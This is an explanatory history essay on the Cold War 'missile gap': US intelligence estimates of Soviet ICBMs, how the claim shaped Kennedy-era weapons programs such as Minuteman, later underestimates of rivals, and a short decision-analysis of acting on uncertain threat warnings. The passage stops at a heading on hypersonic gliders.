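As with the bombers, the services' positions suited their budget interests. The Air Force usually forecast the most Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast the fewest. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force also kept its extensive list of suspected launch sites to itself until an interagency committee, chaired by an Air Force colonel, formally asked for the evidence.

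Budgets do not explain every position. The State Department bought no missiles, yet it favored the high end of the range in February 1960 and estimated more launchers than the CIA in June 1961. The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was within the February 1960 range. Its forecasts for later years, 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964, differed much more from those of the other agencies. It justified them by arguing that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be satisfied with deterrence.

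In September 1961 the Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union had about 50 ICBM launchers. One of its reasons, recorded in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. Aggressive behavior was just as consistent with a bluff, and the Air Force's argument is close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.

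Khrushchev was bluffing. Early in 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had begun mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact in papers they wrote that year. In 1960 the agencies had still not found an ICBM production line or an operational unit. They explained in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that they believed in mass production because the successful tests made Khrushchev's claim more credible.

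US intelligence agencies had a reason to take Khrushchev seriously. The Soviet Union truthfully announced its ICBM test in 1957, and the agencies noted that year that such statements generally rested on real performance. Khrushchev's later bluff worked because he was exaggerating a real achievement, and strict secrecy kept Americans from checking the rest of his claims. He told his son that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. By June 1961 the agencies had reports that Soviet missile officers privately called the suggestion of hundreds of ICBMs "idle talk."

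### Were the estimates reasonable?

Bird and Bird call the estimates of Soviet ICBM strength "reasonable, although erroneous." The Soviet Union had a working ICBM and enough industry to build hundreds. It was also deploying shorter-range missiles in large numbers. In September 1961 new evidence strongly supported the agencies' earlier estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, so the agencies were not overestimating every type of Soviet missile.

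This defense is persuasive for expecting the Soviet Union to build many ICBMs, but much weaker for the numbers. In February 1960, the lowest forecast from any agency for mid-1961 was about 140 launchers, although nobody had confirmed any outside the test range. Analysts knew that the tests were running behind their predictions. By the spring of 1961, they also agreed that the missile was extremely large and dependent on railways. They could not have inferred from this that there would be exactly four launchers, but they had good reason to include very small numbers in the range. An honest forecast might have run from a handful to 200.

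The Army and Navy reached lower estimates from the same evidence, forecasting 50 launchers in August 1960 and estimating only "a few" the following June. Their budgets may have made them more willing to accept low numbers, but they also had a sound argument. Early in 1960 the Army's intelligence chief pointed out that the few ICBMs then available would probably have to be launched from test facilities, because there might be no separate operational base.

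### What corrected the error

In August 1960 the CIA recovered the first film from Corona, its secret photographic satellite program. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though they showed less detail. The early pictures did not settle the argument over Soviet missile numbers. A mission in December 1960 photographed Plesetsk, but in September 1961 the agencies still could not confirm that the site had ICBM launchers.

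Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had begun spying for the United States and Britain. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM program was still practically nonexistent, though he warned that it would eventually produce many missiles. Inlow's reaction was that the evidence for a large program "really hadn't been much." Penkovsky's word alone was not enough to correct the main estimate, which fell only to 50–100 launchers in June.

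Analysts also needed to explain why a country with a successful ICBM would build so few. Part of the answer came from an accident in October 1960, when a new missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Soviet radio said he had died in an air crash, but analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the test range and gradually worked out what had happened. Test launches in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was developing a smaller ICBM, the SS-7, which used storable fuel.

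By September 1961, satellites and other sources had given the agencies good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites had turned out not to be ICBM sites. The photographs revealed three launch complexes, all under construction. Their pads resembled one at Tyuratam that analysts believed was for a new, smaller missile. This fitted Penkovsky's account and the test launches. The Soviet Union had largely skipped deploying its first ICBM and was waiting for the next one.

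On September 21 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even the low figure was more than twice the actual number. Their new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was accurate, since the Soviet Union had 91 by then. Later in the decade, the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had earlier overestimated them, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

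## How did the missile gap claim become weapons programs?

By the time the agencies lowered their estimate in September 1961, Americans had been arguing publicly about Soviet missiles for almost four years. Few had seen an intelligence estimate, so they relied on leaks, speeches and newspaper columns, which usually gave the highest figures and left out the doubts.

### Leaks and charges

The Gaither report was the first major leak. Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts, first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, for what the Arms Control Association describes as a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians. The committee's report, delivered on November 7, 1957, a month after Sputnik, went much further and ranked shelters below the forces needed to deter an attack. It recommended an initial force of 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80. The agencies did not project 500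 Soviet missiles until December, so that projection cannot have caused the committee's alarm.

Eisenhower kept the report secret and ignored most of its advice. In December the reporter Chalmers Roberts described it in the *Washington Post* under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival."

Air Force officers also leaked their estimates. At a 2011 panel, published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the columnist Joseph Alsop and others had built their case on these leaks. In October 1959 Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union could have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, when the United States would have 130. Four months later the Air Force forecast 640 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, but the actual number was 91.

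Senator Symington had led the hearings on the bomber gap. In August 1958, after two meetings with Allen Dulles, he gave President Eisenhower a letter saying that the intelligence agencies were wrong and were misleading him. In a book chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Symington and most other Democrats had heard only the Air Force's figures and concluded that officials who denied the gap must be "knaves or fools."

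Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were misled in the same way. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, and RAND received intelligence only from the Air Force. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they assumed an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies would soon forecast only 50.

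The historian John Prados told the JFK Library panel how a forecast came to be reported as fact in early 1960. Dulles refused to discuss a new estimate with senators, so Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. The 36 was a forecast of Soviet ICBMs for the end of the year, and the 12 was the number of American missiles already in service. Dulles did the division, and the next day's *New York Times* reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

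### Eisenhower's silence

Eisenhower told Symington that his Air Force sources could not know everything that more senior officials knew, but he did not mention the U-2. He was confident partly because his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, had reviewed the old estimates and found that the bomber gap rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories.

Eisenhower did not release the U-2 photographs, and writers usually explain this by his need to protect the flights. The Soviet government already knew about the flights, so the secrecy mainly kept Americans uninformed. Releasing the photographs could have shown that nobody had found a large Soviet missile force, but not that there would never be one, so it would have settled less than these writers assume. The pilots had covered only part of the Soviet Union, partly because Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the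 controversy. The intelligence agencies had the photographs and still forecast a large Soviet force.

### What Kennedy knew in 1960

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, first spoke of a missile gap in August 1958, while preparing to run for reelection. He blamed "penny-pinching" and complacency in the Eisenhower administration. As the Democratic presidential candidate, he predicted on television in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would soon lead in missiles, which he called "very decisive weapons of war." At other times he was more careful, saying he wanted to avoid disputes over numbers and that the country should "err on the side of security."

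Day shows that Dulles briefed Kennedy on July 23, 1960, for just over two hours, on subjects that included Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Kennedy therefore heard only about the Soviet side, though in a common version of the story he learned the truth that month and repeated the missile gap claim anyway.

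Dulles could not have reassured Kennedy that there would be no gap in ICBMs, because no agency was forecasting that. The agencies were then forecasting at least 140 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, and even the Army and Navy's figure in the August estimate was 50. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961) later listed 42 American ICBMs for the same date.

Kennedy's claim was also misleading because it compared only ICBMs, which left out most of the American force. By mid-1961 the United States had 80 missiles on submarines and 1,720 bombers. Symington's witnesses had similarly left out medium bombers in 1956.

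Historians disagree about whether Kennedy believed his claims of a missile gap. Kaplan thinks he did. The Arms Control Association quotes a study that found he "chose to believe the Air Force numbers" over what Eisenhower's officials told him. But Christopher Preble argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) that Kennedy exploited the myth to win the election and that his administration then kept it alive to justify a massive military build-up.

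Preble also recounts that when the scientist Jerome Wiesner told Kennedy after the election that the gap was a fiction, Kennedy replied with a single expletive, "delivered more in anger than in relief." He may have been angry because he had sincerely believed the claim and felt deceived, or because he had lost a useful issue. He later joked with McNamara, on a secret recording, that he was one of the "patriotic and misguided" people who had spread the myth. The evidence is consistent with Kennedy having believed a convenient claim without looking hard for reasons to doubt it. It does not show that he knew the claim was false during the campaign.

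### Which weapons came from the claim?

According to Bird and Bird, the government began or accelerated funding for about a dozen strategic attack programs after the Soviet launches of 1957. The table covers the six main missiles. Thor and Jupiter could fly only about 1,500 miles, so the United States based them in Europe. Polaris was launched from submarines, and Minuteman was a solid-fuel ICBM that crews could launch within minutes from an underground silo. The 1961 numbers and the plans for Atlas, Titan, Polaris and Minuteman come from McNamara.

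| Missile | Start of development | Change after Sputnik | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1951 | In service from September 1959 | 36 in mid-1961, with 135 planned for mid-1963 |
| Titan | 1955 | Larger planned force | 6 in mid-1961, with 114 planned for mid-1964 |
| Thor | 1955 | Production order in late 1957 | 60 in Britain |
| Jupiter | 1955 | Production order in late 1957 | 45 in Italy and Turkey |
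| Polaris | 1956 | First patrol in 1960 instead of 1963 | 80 in mid-1961, with 656 planned for mid-1967 |
| Minuteman | 1958 | New program | None in mid-1961, with 1,000 planned for mid-1967 |

Five of the six programs were under way before Sputnik, so the missile gap claim cannot explain why they existed. It can help explain their speed and size, and why the government bought both Thor and Jupiter, which did nearly the same job. But its effect is hard to separate from the shock of the Soviet launches, which would have produced demands for more missiles even without any estimate.

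The effect of the missile gap claim is easier to see in how many Minuteman missiles the government bought than in the decision to develop them. The Minuteman program began after Sputnik, but engineers had already been working on solid fuel for years, and the Air Force had good reasons to want a cheaper missile that was easier to protect.

### More missiles in 1961

When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, his administration planned for 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines in total, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Kennedy's team thought from the start that these forces were too small. Paul Nitze, who had written much of the Gaither report, led a group that advised the new administration on defense. The group wanted a secure deterrent plus "some admixture of possible 'win' capabilities" in a nuclear war.

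In early February, newspapers reported, apparently based on a briefing by McNamara, that the missile gap was unlikely to appear. That same month, McNamara sped up five Polaris submarines by ten months. In a February 20 review, which the State Department has published, he recommended about $2 billion more for nuclear and conventional forces and a doubling of Minuteman production capacity, but conceded that "much more study" of nuclear war was needed.

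Two supplemental appropriations raised the defense budget by more than 15 percent within months of Kennedy's inauguration, according to Preble's book. The missile gap does not account for all of the increase, because much of the money went to conventional forces, which Kennedy had long wanted to strengthen, and the second request came during a crisis over Berlin.

Not every official had ruled out a gap by February. Kaplan says that senior officials understood by about March that the gap did not exist, but the main estimate in June still put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 50 to 100. It is therefore unfair to treat the first increases as a response to a threat that everyone knew was imaginary. That criticism applies better to McNamara's autumn decisions.

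### Why 1,000 Minutemen?

McNamara sent the White House his plan for the next five years shortly after September 23, 1961. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, although the intelligence agencies had just lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25. He wrote that the Soviet build-up was "not a crash program" and expected 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964, when the United States would have about 850. Yet he recommended 1,000 Minutemen by mid-1967, 100 of them on trains, and his plan raised the total to 1,200 by mid-1969.

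The Air Force wanted 2,600 by mid-1967. General LeMay, by then its chief of staff, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that McNamara's reductions were "not justified." McNamara answered with calculations of what each force could destroy after absorbing a Soviet attack. These are his middle estimates for 1967:

| Target | McNamara's force | Force the services wanted |
|---|---|---|
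| Industrial floor space in large cities | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82% | 97% |
| Protected ICBM sites | 7% | 25% |

The services' plans, including extra bombers and Polaris submarines, would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara concluded that they would add too little to justify the money.

McNamara's figures justify rejecting 2,600 Minutemen, but they are a poor argument for building 1,000. Soviet ICBM sites, most of them protected, made up between a third and more than half of the targets he listed for 1967. He admitted there was no evidence yet that the Soviet Union was protecting its missiles, though he thought it a logical step. The Soviet Union did later put hundreds of ICBMs in silos, but by his own calculation his force would have destroyed only 7 percent of protected sites.

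He also defended his plan as insurance against a sudden Soviet build-up. But he was already expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and he was confident that the United States would detect a larger Soviet program in time to respond. The spare capacity already provided insurance, which weakened the case for building so many missiles in advance.

*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* set out the views of the president's senior advisers and the Budget Bureau. They agreed that the larger forces the military wanted were unnecessary, and most thought McNamara's force was also larger than military needs could justify. McNamara's own analysis suggested that a smaller force would be enough, especially given the new intelligence. The advisers asked why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already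 approved could threaten about 150. They also asked whether the build-up might provoke a Soviet one that would not otherwise happen.

The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen, a deputy to Kennedy's national security adviser, urged cuts in the missile program, but McNamara's priorities largely prevailed.

The best explanation for McNamara's choice of 1,000 Minutemen is political. In Kaplan's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000, the command in charge of the bombers and ICBMs wanted 10,000, and the White House wanted 600. Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000. "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to," McNamara replied. In November, 600 Minutemen were already on order, so the White House probably wanted to stop there. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels*, a detailed history of the Kennedy missile program, also attributes the size of the force largely to political and bureaucratic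 bargaining.

The missile gap claim affected that bargaining even after officials stopped believing it. Kennedy had campaigned on the need for more missiles, and his advisers warned in November that it might take "a major effort" to change the widespread belief that security required ever more missiles. They suggested emphasizing in the budget presentation that the build-up was slowing.

The argument over how many missiles to build continued for years. In November 1963 Major W. Y. Smith, a White House staff officer, reported in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* that Kaysen thought 950 Minutemen could do almost the same job as 1,200. Smith opposed slowing the buildup too much because he thought pressure on Soviet resources would make arms control agreements more likely. By then the case for more missiles no longer depended on a Soviet lead. The Minuteman force eventually stopped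 growing at 1,000 missiles.

### The cost

Smith put the cost of 950 Minutemen at $10.2 billion through mid-1969. The missile gap claim did not cause all of that spending, since Eisenhower had already planned for 540. McNamara's plan was close to Eisenhower's until mid-1964, when it called for 600 Minutemen and enough Polaris missiles for 18 submarines. By mid-1967, the plan called for 460 more Minutemen and 22 more submarines than Eisenhower's last targets. At the prices in McNamara's memo, these additions would have cost about $7.5 billion to buy, including nearly $1.9 billion for the 100 missiles on trains. By comparison, the 1962 budget for all strategic nuclear forces was $9.3 billion. The $7.5 billion is probably the most that Kennedy's decisions added in purchase costs, because another president might also have bought more missiles after 1964.

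The rush also produced weapons with short service lives. Thor and Jupiter were out of service by the end of 1963, and the Air Force had retired Atlas and the first model of Titan by 1965. McNamara had expected to keep 117 Atlases until at least 1967.

In 1967 President Johnson, who had led Senate hearings on the missile gap, said satellites had shown that American guesses about Soviet missiles were "way off." He added, "We were building things we didn't need to build." Johnson did not say which things he meant, but the strongest candidates are the duplicate Thor and Jupiter programs and the last several hundred Minuteman missiles.

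### The case for building them anyway

Defenders of the programs can argue that the main problem was always the vulnerability of American forces, not the number of Soviet missiles. American bombers stood on a limited number of unprotected bases, where a fairly small surprise attack could have destroyed many of them. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror," published in January 1959, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than how much American force would survive a Soviet attack. McNamara agreed, noting that the United States could outnumber the Soviet Union three to one in ICBMs and still lack an adequate deterrent if its missiles were unprotected and close together.

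This is a strong case for Polaris and for putting Minutemen in silos. Submarines at sea were very hard to find, and leaders who knew that their weapons would survive had less reason to launch them in a hurry. But Kaplan points out that Wohlstetter's argument relied on the same pessimistic estimates as the missile gap claim, because the bombers were in much less danger if the Soviet Union had four ICBMs than if it had 150. The Soviet Union would eventually have enough missiles to threaten the bombers, so the United States needed protected forces, but it had more time to build them than Wohlstetter thought.

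The argument that the United States needed forces able to survive an attack does little to justify the number of missiles. Kennedy's advisers accepted that need and still thought fewer would be enough. The argument also does not justify the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which stood above ground and were easy targets.

### The Soviet response and Cuba

In mid-1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev's boasts had helped produce this imbalance by encouraging Americans to build more missiles than they otherwise might have.

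The Soviet Union later built more than 1,000 ICBMs. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred it to do so, but he acknowledges that others believe it would have built them anyway. Their view has some support, because Soviet engineers were already developing better missiles before Kennedy took office. The American build-up more plausibly affected how quickly the Soviet Union built missiles, and how many, than whether it built a large force.

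Historians also disagree about the link to the Cuban missile crisis. According to an article on the History News Network, John Lewis Gaddis suggests that the crisis may have stemmed from Kennedy's posturing during and after the election. Naftali puts more weight on the October 1961 speech in which McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, ended the missile gap claim by announcing that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev's strategy had depended on Americans not knowing this. Naftali argues that Khrushchev felt exposed and decided to frighten the United States by applying pressure around the world, which led him to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and the United States had backed a failed one in April 1961.

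If Naftali is right, the false claim was only an indirect cause. American satellites would have exposed Khrushchev's weakness no matter who won the election, though Washington could have privately told him what it knew instead of announcing it in a speech.

The Jupiter missiles, which the Defense Department had rushed into production after Sputnik, are a more direct connection. Kaplan recounts that early in the crisis Kennedy said the Soviet move was as dangerous as putting American missiles in Turkey would be, and someone reminded him that the United States already had Jupiters there. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement.

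## When were rivals underestimated, and which error costs more?

The US government expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and in the 1960s it forecast far too few Soviet missiles. Yet after the missile gap, many Americans came to believe that their government always exaggerated Soviet strength.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. In October 1946, CIA analysts had expected one between 1950 and 1953. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) finds that their later forecasts were more precise but less accurate. In July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953. Analysts repeated those dates five days before the test.

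The "most probable" date was therefore almost four years too late. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) put the error at five years or more in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, although they cite Hillenkoetter's memorandum.

The analysts went wrong mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore there, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the main foreign sources. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Chemists could use this calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. By June, the analysts recognized that the shipments pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. They dismissed the idea because they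 believed the Soviet Union had too little ore for such a project.

Those who underestimated their rival had trusted an assumption about resources over evidence of production. During the missile gap, analysts made nearly the opposite mistake, inferring from factory capacity that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles nobody could find.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter tested the belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 forecasts by defense secretaries, made between 1962 and 1971, of how many ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have. The actual Soviet force exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of the range in 42.

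On average, the middle forecast for ICBMs was two-thirds of the actual number. This understates the error, because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when the secretaries made their forecasts. If we count only ICBMs that the Soviet Union had not yet started by then, it added about three times as many as the middle forecast.

Officials revised many of the same predictions each year, so the 51 forecasts were not independent, and one bad assumption could make dozens of them wrong. The series also began just after the largest overestimates had ended. But Wohlstetter thought officials had erred in both directions, and that the underestimates had lasted much longer than the missile gap.

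The secret intelligence estimates of the period support his argument. In October 1963 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). They wrote that Soviet leaders did not seem to be trying to match American numbers and would struggle to pay for a much larger force alongside missile defenses and a space program. Garthoff gives the forecasts for later years and the actual numbers:

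| Estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The 1964 forecast of Soviet launchers in 1970 was at least 671 too low, whereas the missile-gap forecast of February 1960 for mid-1961 was at most 196 too high. The 1960 error was far worse in proportion, because that forecast was at least 35 times the actual number, while the Soviet Union had two to three and a half times as many launchers in 1970 as forecast.

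The Air Force, which had been furthest from the truth during the missile gap, was now closest. In 1963 it forecast 600 to 1,000 launchers, a range that included the actual number. It still stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, so its bias was a poor guide to its accuracy. A year later, even the Air Force's forecast was far too low, at 600 to 900.

Wohlstetter blamed the underestimates on an American theory that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few cities. Officials assumed that Soviet leaders accepted this theory and would stop at a few hundred missiles. The United States had not followed the theory either. Garthoff points out that it was already building more than 1,000 ICBMs in the name of deterrence, which should have suggested that the Soviet Union would want a similar number. In this case, analysts would have done better to assume that Soviet leaders would act as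 American leaders had.

These underestimates did not mean that the United States had fallen behind. It stopped adding missiles in 1967 because it was putting several warheads on each one. In 1980 it still had 9,200 warheads on its long-range forces, compared with 6,000 for the Soviet Union.

### Team B

The underestimates convinced some critics that the CIA was complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts examine the secret evidence and write a rival assessment. Three panels studied Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

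Outside reviewers can expose assumptions that insiders no longer notice, but the Team B exercise looked for errors in only one direction. According to the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), the panel had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested, but not whether they were less threatening.

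Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, a charge that had some merit after the forecasts of the 1960s. Team B argued that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. But its own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was 235. It also forecast a mobile missile defense that the Soviet Union never fielded. Garthoff writes that Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and would not increase it for nine years, but Team B saw no sign that the civilian economy was limiting Soviet military programs.

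Garthoff is a former CIA estimator, so he is not a neutral judge of the CIA's critics. But Soviet archives support him on missile accuracy. The table's figures come from Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. Each distance is the radius within which half of the warheads would land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile.

| Soviet missiles | US estimate before Team B | US estimate after Team B | Soviet records |
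|---|---|---|---|
| First with independently aimed warheads, from 1974 | 470 m | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 280 m | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The CIA had already overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and after Team B the overestimate grew. Accuracy matters greatly in an attack on underground silos, because halving the miss distance helps about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. In 1981 American intelligence reported that Soviet ICBMs could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991. By then, fear of a "window of vulnerability" had helped justify a new American ICBM, the MX.

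Soviet objectives are harder to check than missile accuracy. Senior Soviet officers said after the Cold War that they had not sought the ability to win by striking first. In *Team B*, a defense of the exercise written ten years later, Pipes recalls an American official saying that failure to prepare to win a war would be grounds for impeaching anyone in his office. The remark weakens Team B's case because it suggests that a government can plan to win a nuclear war without wanting to start one.

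### Two hidden programs

While Team B was warning about bombers and missile defenses, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons program. It had signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but then built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible.

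American intelligence was right that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but did not know how large it was. Satellites were little help, because equipment for growing dangerous bacteria sits indoors and looks much like equipment for making vaccines. The scale became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He and later defectors described a program that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons using plague and smallpox.

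American analysts also knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but they missed much of its program before the 1991 Gulf War. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. One method used giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few analysts expected anyone to revive. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but international inspectors later found more than 20.

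Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in 2002 that analysts had told him before the war that Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a bomb. He said they learned afterward that Iraq had been perhaps within a year of one. Many experts thought Iraq had needed more than a year because it had enriched very little uranium, but the prewar estimates still overstated the time it needed. Cheney told the story while arguing for another war with Iraq, but the earlier underestimate was poor evidence that Iraq had an active nuclear program in 2002.

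### China's nuclear arsenal

American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were too high for decades and then too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China had about 150 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994, when it probably had fewer than 250. In 1999 the agency projected up to about 460 by 2020. In *Hypersonic Hype*, a university thesis finished in June 2020, Breitenbach charts these repeated overestimates and argues that China could build enough weapons for a first strike only slowly and at great expense. That record made it reasonable to doubt the next warning.

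In September 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China's nuclear warheads numbered in the low 200s and expected the stockpile to at least double within ten years. The following summer, independent researchers studying commercial satellite images found three fields with about 300 new missile silos. By 2022 the Pentagon was reporting more than 400 warheads, so the stockpile had apparently doubled in about two years instead of ten. The Pentagon's estimate for mid-2024 was more than 600.

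Part of this growth comes from different ways of counting. The Pentagon's 2020 figure covered only operational warheads, while independent researchers counted about 320 in total. Even by the researchers' count, China had nearly doubled its arsenal by the start of 2025, much faster than the Pentagon had forecast in 2020.

The new silos could also have led to another overestimate. Filling 300 silos with missiles carrying three warheads each would have added 900 warheads. In a December 2025 report, the Pentagon said China had probably loaded a little over 100 of the silos. It also said that warhead production had slowed and that the stockpile was still in the low 600s at the end of 2024, but it kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

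China would need to add about 65 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. The Pentagon's figures since 2020 imply growth of roughly 100 a year, while the independent counts imply slightly fewer than 65. As of 2026, the forecast looks plausible but could prove too high.

### Acting on a doubtful gap

Officials often have to decide what to do before they know whether they are overestimating or underestimating a rival. As an invented example, suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has opened a real gap. Ignoring a real gap would leave them 9 units worse off than responding to it, and responding to a false gap would leave them 1 unit worse off than ignoring it.

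The average loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from ignoring the warning and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from answering it. The officials should therefore answer it, even though the gap probably does not exist. The losses are equal when the chance of a gap is 1/(1+9), or 10 percent, so answering is the better choice above that level.

This is the best argument for preparing against unlikely threats, but it assumes a false alarm does little harm. Haste can cause accidents, and the rival may respond with a build-up of its own. If these effects raise the harm from a false alarm to 4, the threshold becomes 4/(4+9), or about 31 percent. At a 20 percent chance of a real gap, the average harm is 3.2 from answering now and still 1.8 from ignoring the threat, so the officials should hold back. If a rushed response would also prevent only half of the harm from a real gap, the threshold rises to 4/(4+4.5), or about 47 percent.

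The harm from ignoring a real gap also varies. When the United States underestimated Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s, it lost little militarily, because it already had a large force that could survive an attack. An Iraqi bomb would have mattered far more, since Iraq's neighbors had much less protection. An overestimate does not always lead to more weapons. Wohlstetter notes in *Rivals, but No "Race"* that McNamara rejected a large missile defense partly because he expected Soviet missiles to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defenses after analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not arrive until the late 1960s.

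The greater harm from one error can justify a hedge, but it does not make the gap more likely. Analysts who see a 20 percent chance of a gap should report 20 percent, however harmful either error would be. If they expect 100 missiles but report 150 to be safe, a planner who does not know they padded the figure may add another 50 percent and prepare for 225. Padding also does not reliably prevent underestimates. McNamara said that the top of his forecast range was higher than anything in the intelligence estimates, yet the Soviet Union usually exceeded it.

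Getting better information is often better than acting or waiting without it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a real gap, missing it causes a loss of 9, and a false alarm causes a loss of 4. Suppose also that new satellite photographs would detect 90 percent of real gaps and wrongly suggest a gap in 10 percent of cases where none existed. Officials who followed the photographs would face an average loss of (0.2 × 0.1 × 9) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 4) = 0.5. Without the photographs, their best choice would be to wait, with an average loss of 1.8, so the photographs are worth up to 1.3. They would be worth less, about 0.5, if a false alarm caused a loss of only 1.

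President Johnson made a similar argument in 1967, when he said that satellite photography alone was worth ten times what the United States had spent on its space program. But photographs could not have shown the size of Biopreparat, and a country that waits for proof may have too little time to respond. While gathering evidence, officials can begin the slow parts of a response that would be useful whatever the evidence shows, such as protecting their own forces or adding production capacity, without ordering the weapons.

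## Did China open a hypersonic weapons gap in 2021?

In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had sent a nuclear-capable glider around the world. American officials compared the flight to Sputnik, and in 2023 the RAND commentary *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* listed a "hypersonic missile gap" among current American anxieties. Unlike the missile gap, this one had a solid basis, because China had already fielded a hypersonic glider and the United States had not.

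### How a glider flies

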